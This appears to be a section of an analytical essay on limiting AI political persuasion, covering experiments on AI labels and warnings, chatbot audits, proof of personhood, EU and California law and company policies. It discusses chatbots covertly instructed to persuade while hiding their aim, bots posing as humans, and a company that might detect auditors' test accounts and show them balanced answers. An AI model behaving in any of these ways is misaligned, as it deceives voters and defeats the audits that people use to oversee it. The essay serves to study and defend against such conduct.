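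This suggests that AI does not destroy trust in a political thread simply by being there. Users know that Grok is an AI, and it counts as one voice however many people consult it. They can also dispute its answer in the next reply. The moderators of r/changemyview objected to AI comments that members had not agreed to and could not identify, and neither objection applies when a user calls on an assistant by name.

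Grok might even make argument seem more worthwhile if it settles a factual point that two strangers would otherwise spend an hour on. Suppose Ruth and the cyclist disagree about whether cars with a disabled badge can use the street before noon. If Grok answered correctly and linked to the plan, they could move on to whether noon is late enough, which they can't settle by looking it up.

But both of them would depend on a single company's chatbot, whose instructions can change overnight, as Grok's remarks about South Africa showed. Asking Grok also doesn't show that people trust it. The cyclist may tag it because he already knows what the answer will be and wants Ruth to lose in front of an audience. If the answer supports Ruth instead, he can ignore it or call it biased. To find out whether Grok's answers settle disputes, researchers would have to look at what people write after an answer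 contradicts them.

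## What disclosure, warnings, audits and law can do

Voters can learn from a label that a supposed neighbour they are arguing with online is an AI, and from a warning that a campaign's chatbot will give them only one side. Labels and warnings don't help if the company behind a chatbot they use has secretly instructed it to favour a candidate, because the company won't disclose the instruction. Somebody would have to audit the chatbot to find out.

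### Labels and persuasion

Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points further than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

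Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it made no detectable difference.

Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people's ratings of an argument poorly predict whether it changes their minds, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after people read an argument.

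The same question matters more for conversations, which persuade more than single messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot always had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was doing so, and only the notice on the screen varied.

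| Notice | Average change in support, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed here partly because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of each group said so afterwards, and 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Boissin and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that mistaking the AI for a human also made little difference to its effect on those beliefs. When they told participants the chatbot was an expert, 45% clearly referred to a human in their later comments and 21% suspected an AI.

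One result, however, suggests that labels could make chatbots less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when participants were told the chatbot was an AI, and by 5.9 points more when they were told it was a human. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, and those people may have been harder to persuade in general, although their initial beliefs were similar. Still, a persuader may gain from posing as a human on some subjects, perhaps those on which people distrust machines, and a label would remove that gain.

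### What labels may still protect

These experiments all varied the apparent author of a single argument. They did not test the main concern of the shared-discussion view, that a swarm misleads people about how many others agree. If ten accounts that appear to belong to residents complain about an election count and all ten carry an AI label, a voter has no reason to treat them as ten independent witnesses. She may find each complaint as convincing as she would without the label and still judge public opinion in the city correctly.

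Harari favours a ban on bots posing as humans because people waste effort on them. Labels could also spare people that effort. With a label, a reader would know that an account claiming to be a trauma counsellor is a bot. Researchers could test these benefits by having people take part in a thread about a proposed closure, with or without labels, then asking them to estimate how many residents support the closure and counting their replies to humans.

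Partial compliance complicates this. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them AI, and 80 of those label themselves. The share of AI among the unlabelled accounts falls from 10% to about 2%:

(100 − 80) ÷ (1,000 − 80) ≈ 2.2%

Ruth can reasonably trust an unlabelled account more than before. But the 20 accounts that broke the rule also benefit from that trust, and they probably belong to the operators with the most to hide. A labelling rule that nobody enforces could therefore help the worst accounts.

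### Warnings

The last row of the table suggests that people resist a chatbot more once they know what it is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar effect from a more general warning. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that LLMs can make mistakes and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

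Warnings that named the side the chatbot would take had no detectable advantage over a general warning. This is useful because a school or library could give a general warning without knowing which chatbots have political instructions.

The effect sounds smaller in points than as a percentage. In Orchinik and Rand's pooled results, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. The study had no group without a persuasive conversation, and the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, so some of the change may have been extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the actual persuasion.

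A warning about political bias had a smaller effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct that belief in three rounds of conversation.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief, 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
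|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Republicans read a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned left, and Democrats read one that it leaned right. The warnings made the chatbot less persuasive to both groups, so a warning can work without identifying the chatbot's real slant.

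Another group read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that this notice had no detectable effect, although it resembled Orchinik and Rand's warning. The results may differ because the notice described an accidental flaw, while Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that somebody had told the chatbot to manipulate people. The experiments also covered different topics, so this explanation needs a direct test.

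In the experiments by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who were warned resisted mostly by arguing back more, and they did not cut the conversation short. Outside a study, many of them might never start such a conversation.

### What warnings cost

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, so their warning made people less likely to accept accurate corrections. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34% of those who got no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. A politician whose claims chatbots keep correcting therefore has an incentive to call chatbots biased.

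The stronger warning also reduced trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10 SD and willingness to have such a conversation again by 0.20 SD. Orchinik and Rand estimated a fall in trust of 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant (the interval ran from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). If trust ratings have an SD of about 25 points, 0.10 SD is 2.5 points, roughly the largest fall in their interval. The two results are therefore closer than they look, though Orchinik and Rand's warning probably still reduces trust less than an accusation of party bias does.

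Nobody has yet shown that warnings make people more discerning. To find out, researchers could randomise both the warning and the accuracy of the chatbot:

| | Accurate chatbot | Misleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 points | 10 points |
| A warning that makes people suspicious | 5 | 5 |
| A warning that makes people discerning | 9 | 3 |

The figures are invented, but the existing experiments fit the second row at least as well as the third. People in persuasion studies could hardly tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones, so a warning that only told people to be careful would probably make them more suspicious of both.

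Disclosing the chatbot's aim has a different drawback for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. But the notice also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. A campaign that was open from the start would have nothing so damaging to disclose, and might lose less than half of its effect. People may also stop reading such notices once they appear on every chatbot.

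### Audits

A covert instruction has to show in what the chatbot writes, as Velez and colleagues point out, so outsiders can look for it. They could proceed like this:

1. Auditors write several hundred questions that ordinary users might ask, such as how to compare two job offers or what a ballot measure would do.
2. They put each question to the chatbot many times, because an LLM's answers vary and a policy may come up in one answer but not the next.
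3. They repeat the identical questions every week and put them to competing chatbots as well.
4. Assessors who don't know the date or the chatbot record which policies each answer mentions and which side it favours.
5. The auditors look for a sudden change that the news doesn't explain and that competitors don't share.

The number of questions is manageable. Velez and colleagues' instruction led their chatbot to mention a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose that the ordinary version mentions it in 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, auditors would need this many conversations with each version:

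n = 2.8² × (0.034 × 0.966 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.034 − 0.005)² ≈ 350

Auditors would need fewer conversations if they asked mainly about jobs and money. But this assumes they know which policy to look for. If they check 100 policies at the usual 5% standard, about five will seem to have changed even if none has, so they need a stricter standard and more conversations. A company that pushed its chatbot generally to the left or right would be easier to catch, because the answers would change on many subjects at once.

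Personalised chats are much harder to audit. A company could vary its secret instruction according to what the chatbot has stored about each user, or target only undecided voters in one state. An auditor using a new account with no history might get balanced answers. Auditors could give test accounts invented histories and opinions, but they can't cover every combination. The company might also detect the test accounts and give them balanced answers, just as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

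Auditors also have to test the product that voters use, because a secret instruction in that product could be missing from the company's developer interface. Some of Claude's safeguards may have been missing from the developer interface used in the test of answers about voting.

Real users could fill some of the gap by donating their conversations, but volunteers aren't typical users, and their chats contain other people's private information as well as their own. An inspector with legal access to the company could read its system prompts and compare them over time. That would expose an instruction like the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa, but not a slant from post-training, which isn't written in the prompt. If the slant was there before the first audit, auditors wouldn't see a change either, and would have to compare the chatbot with others.

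An audit may also show that answers changed but not why. An accidental slant affects voters just as a deliberate one does, so a company should have to explain any large shift, whether or not it was intended.

### Proof of personhood

Labels depend on operators to identify their own bots. Proof of personhood asks people to show that they are human instead, ideally without saying who they are. A typical design works as follows:

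1. An issuer checks that Ruth is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might check her passport, meet her or scan her iris.
2. It puts a digitally signed credential on her phone, containing a secret number that only the phone knows.
3. When she joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
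4. The phone also sends a code calculated from her secret number and the forum's name:

code = hash(secret number, forum name)

A hash is a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input and that nobody can practically reverse. If Ruth opens a second account on the forum, her code will be the same, so the forum will detect the duplicate. Her code will be different on another site, so the two sites can't use it to link her accounts.

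Requiring a credential that proves personhood limits how many accounts each person can run, so it works better against swarms than against persuasion. An operator posting ten complaints about an election count from ten accounts would need ten people's credentials. Some people would rent theirs out. At $20 each, a thousand credentials would cost $20,000, which might stop a prankster but not a government. A credential also doesn't show who is writing, since someone could prove that they are human and then let an AI agent post for them.

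The issuer creates a privacy risk because it has to keep some record of the people it has checked, to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. If somebody steals a record made up of iris scans, the people scanned can't get new irises. People without passports or smartphones may be unable to join discussions, and a government that controlled the issuer could deny credentials to its critics. The mathematics protects Ruth's privacy from the forum only if the people who build the system use it properly.

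Limiting each person to one code would weaken anonymity. People on forums such as r/changemyview often open a second account to write about something painful, such as abuse. The forum would know that both accounts belonged to the same member, even if it didn't know her name. The forum could issue each person a separate code for each subject, but then a swarm's operator would get more accounts too.

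Another approach is to have AI agents, rather than people, identify themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and of what its owner has authorised it to do. People would keep their anonymity, but the wallets would not expose an agent pretending to be human, because it would not show one.

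### What the law covers

| Rule | In application since | What it covers | Main limit for politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive AI | It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they face an AI | It doesn't require the AI's aim |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Hidden bots used to sell something or influence a vote | The operator must intend to deceive |

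The European Union's ban on AI manipulation, which Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory dates to February 2025, is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend the manipulation.

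The harm condition is the main obstacle to applying this rule to politics. The official guidance covers financial, physical and psychological harm, and a changed vote does not clearly fit any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. A company that copied Velez and colleagues' chatbot would be using a deceptive technique, but it could argue that making people slightly more favourable to a basic income harms nobody. A chatbot that made a lonely voter ill with fear would be a much clearer case of harm.

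Article 50 goes further and requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines, the European Commission includes social media bots and AI agents, and wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for too. Dana would then have to introduce itself as an AI working for a landlords' association. That comes close to disclosing its aim, which is the kind of notice that reduced persuasion. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

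This duty doesn't apply if a campaign worker reviews an AI's drafts and sends them herself, because the conversation is then between humans. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, though researchers must still follow ethics rules and data protection law. An experiment like the University of Zurich's might therefore be exempt from Article 50 but still be unlawful or unethical.

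A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the operator is also trying to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers public websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, but places no duty on them.

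The law would probably cover a hidden bot that spread a false voting date on X, but it would not cover one that argued about immigration without any connection to an election. It might also not cover a hidden bot that made only true claims about a candidate. Because the law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automated, an operator could avoid it by writing a substantial share of the posts by hand.

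### Company policies and open models

AI companies can forbid what the law allows, and their rules on politics differ. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic narrowed a similarly broad ban in September 2025. It now allows more political discussion and policy research, but prohibits uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for a campaign. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024, which applies to Google DeepMind's Gemini models, prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive, but doesn't ban campaigning as such.

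OpenAI's rule forbids the agent that texts Ruth about the street closure, tells her that it is an AI and keeps notes on her mother. Anthropic's probably does too, because the agent targets individual voters. Google's seems to allow it as long as the agent's claims are honest.

The companies also differ in how they treat persuasion when they assess the dangers of new models. OpenAI removed it from the list of severe risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. These frameworks concern very large harms, so neither decision has much bearing on an ordinary local campaign.

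A company can enforce its rules only on people who use its service, not on somebody who tunes a small open model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. A developer also can't recall an open model once people have copied it. The EU's disclosure duty does apply to open-source AI systems, but a regulator has to find the operator before enforcing it.

Company rules are therefore most useful against campaigns that have a reputation to protect. They are unsuited to restraining the company itself, since OpenAI's ban on campaigning by its customers does not let outsiders check the instructions OpenAI gives ChatGPT.

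### The free-speech objection

Critics of these rules argue that an AI account is a person's way of speaking. A landlords' association has the right to argue against a rent cap, and tenants have the right to hear its case, whether a person or an AI writes it. Anonymous political speech also has a long history, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. To enforce a rule against hidden bots, officials would have to find out who runs anonymous accounts, and some will belong to human critics whose opponents have accused them of being bots.

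Supporters reply that a label doesn't suppress any argument and needn't name anyone. Harari adds that the right to free speech belongs to humans, not bots. American courts have also accepted some disclosure requirements in politics. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that political advertisements say who is responsible for them.

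In experiments, an AI label doesn't make a message less persuasive. This unexpectedly helps supporters of labels, because a campaign can hardly complain that the label silences it. The case for labels then rests on people being entitled to know who they are talking to.

A compulsory notice of the chatbot's aim is harder to defend, because it roughly halves the effect of lawful speech. Supporters can say that the lost half depended on people not knowing the aim. Critics can answer that human canvassers don't have to begin by reading out their training manuals. The supporters' argument is convincing when the chatbot has presented itself as neutral, but much less so when it has already said which side it is on.

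A general ban on manipulative political speech would be the most dangerous of these rules. Officials would have to decide whether a one-sided account of a carbon tax was manipulation or ordinary campaigning while working for a government that had a position on the tax.
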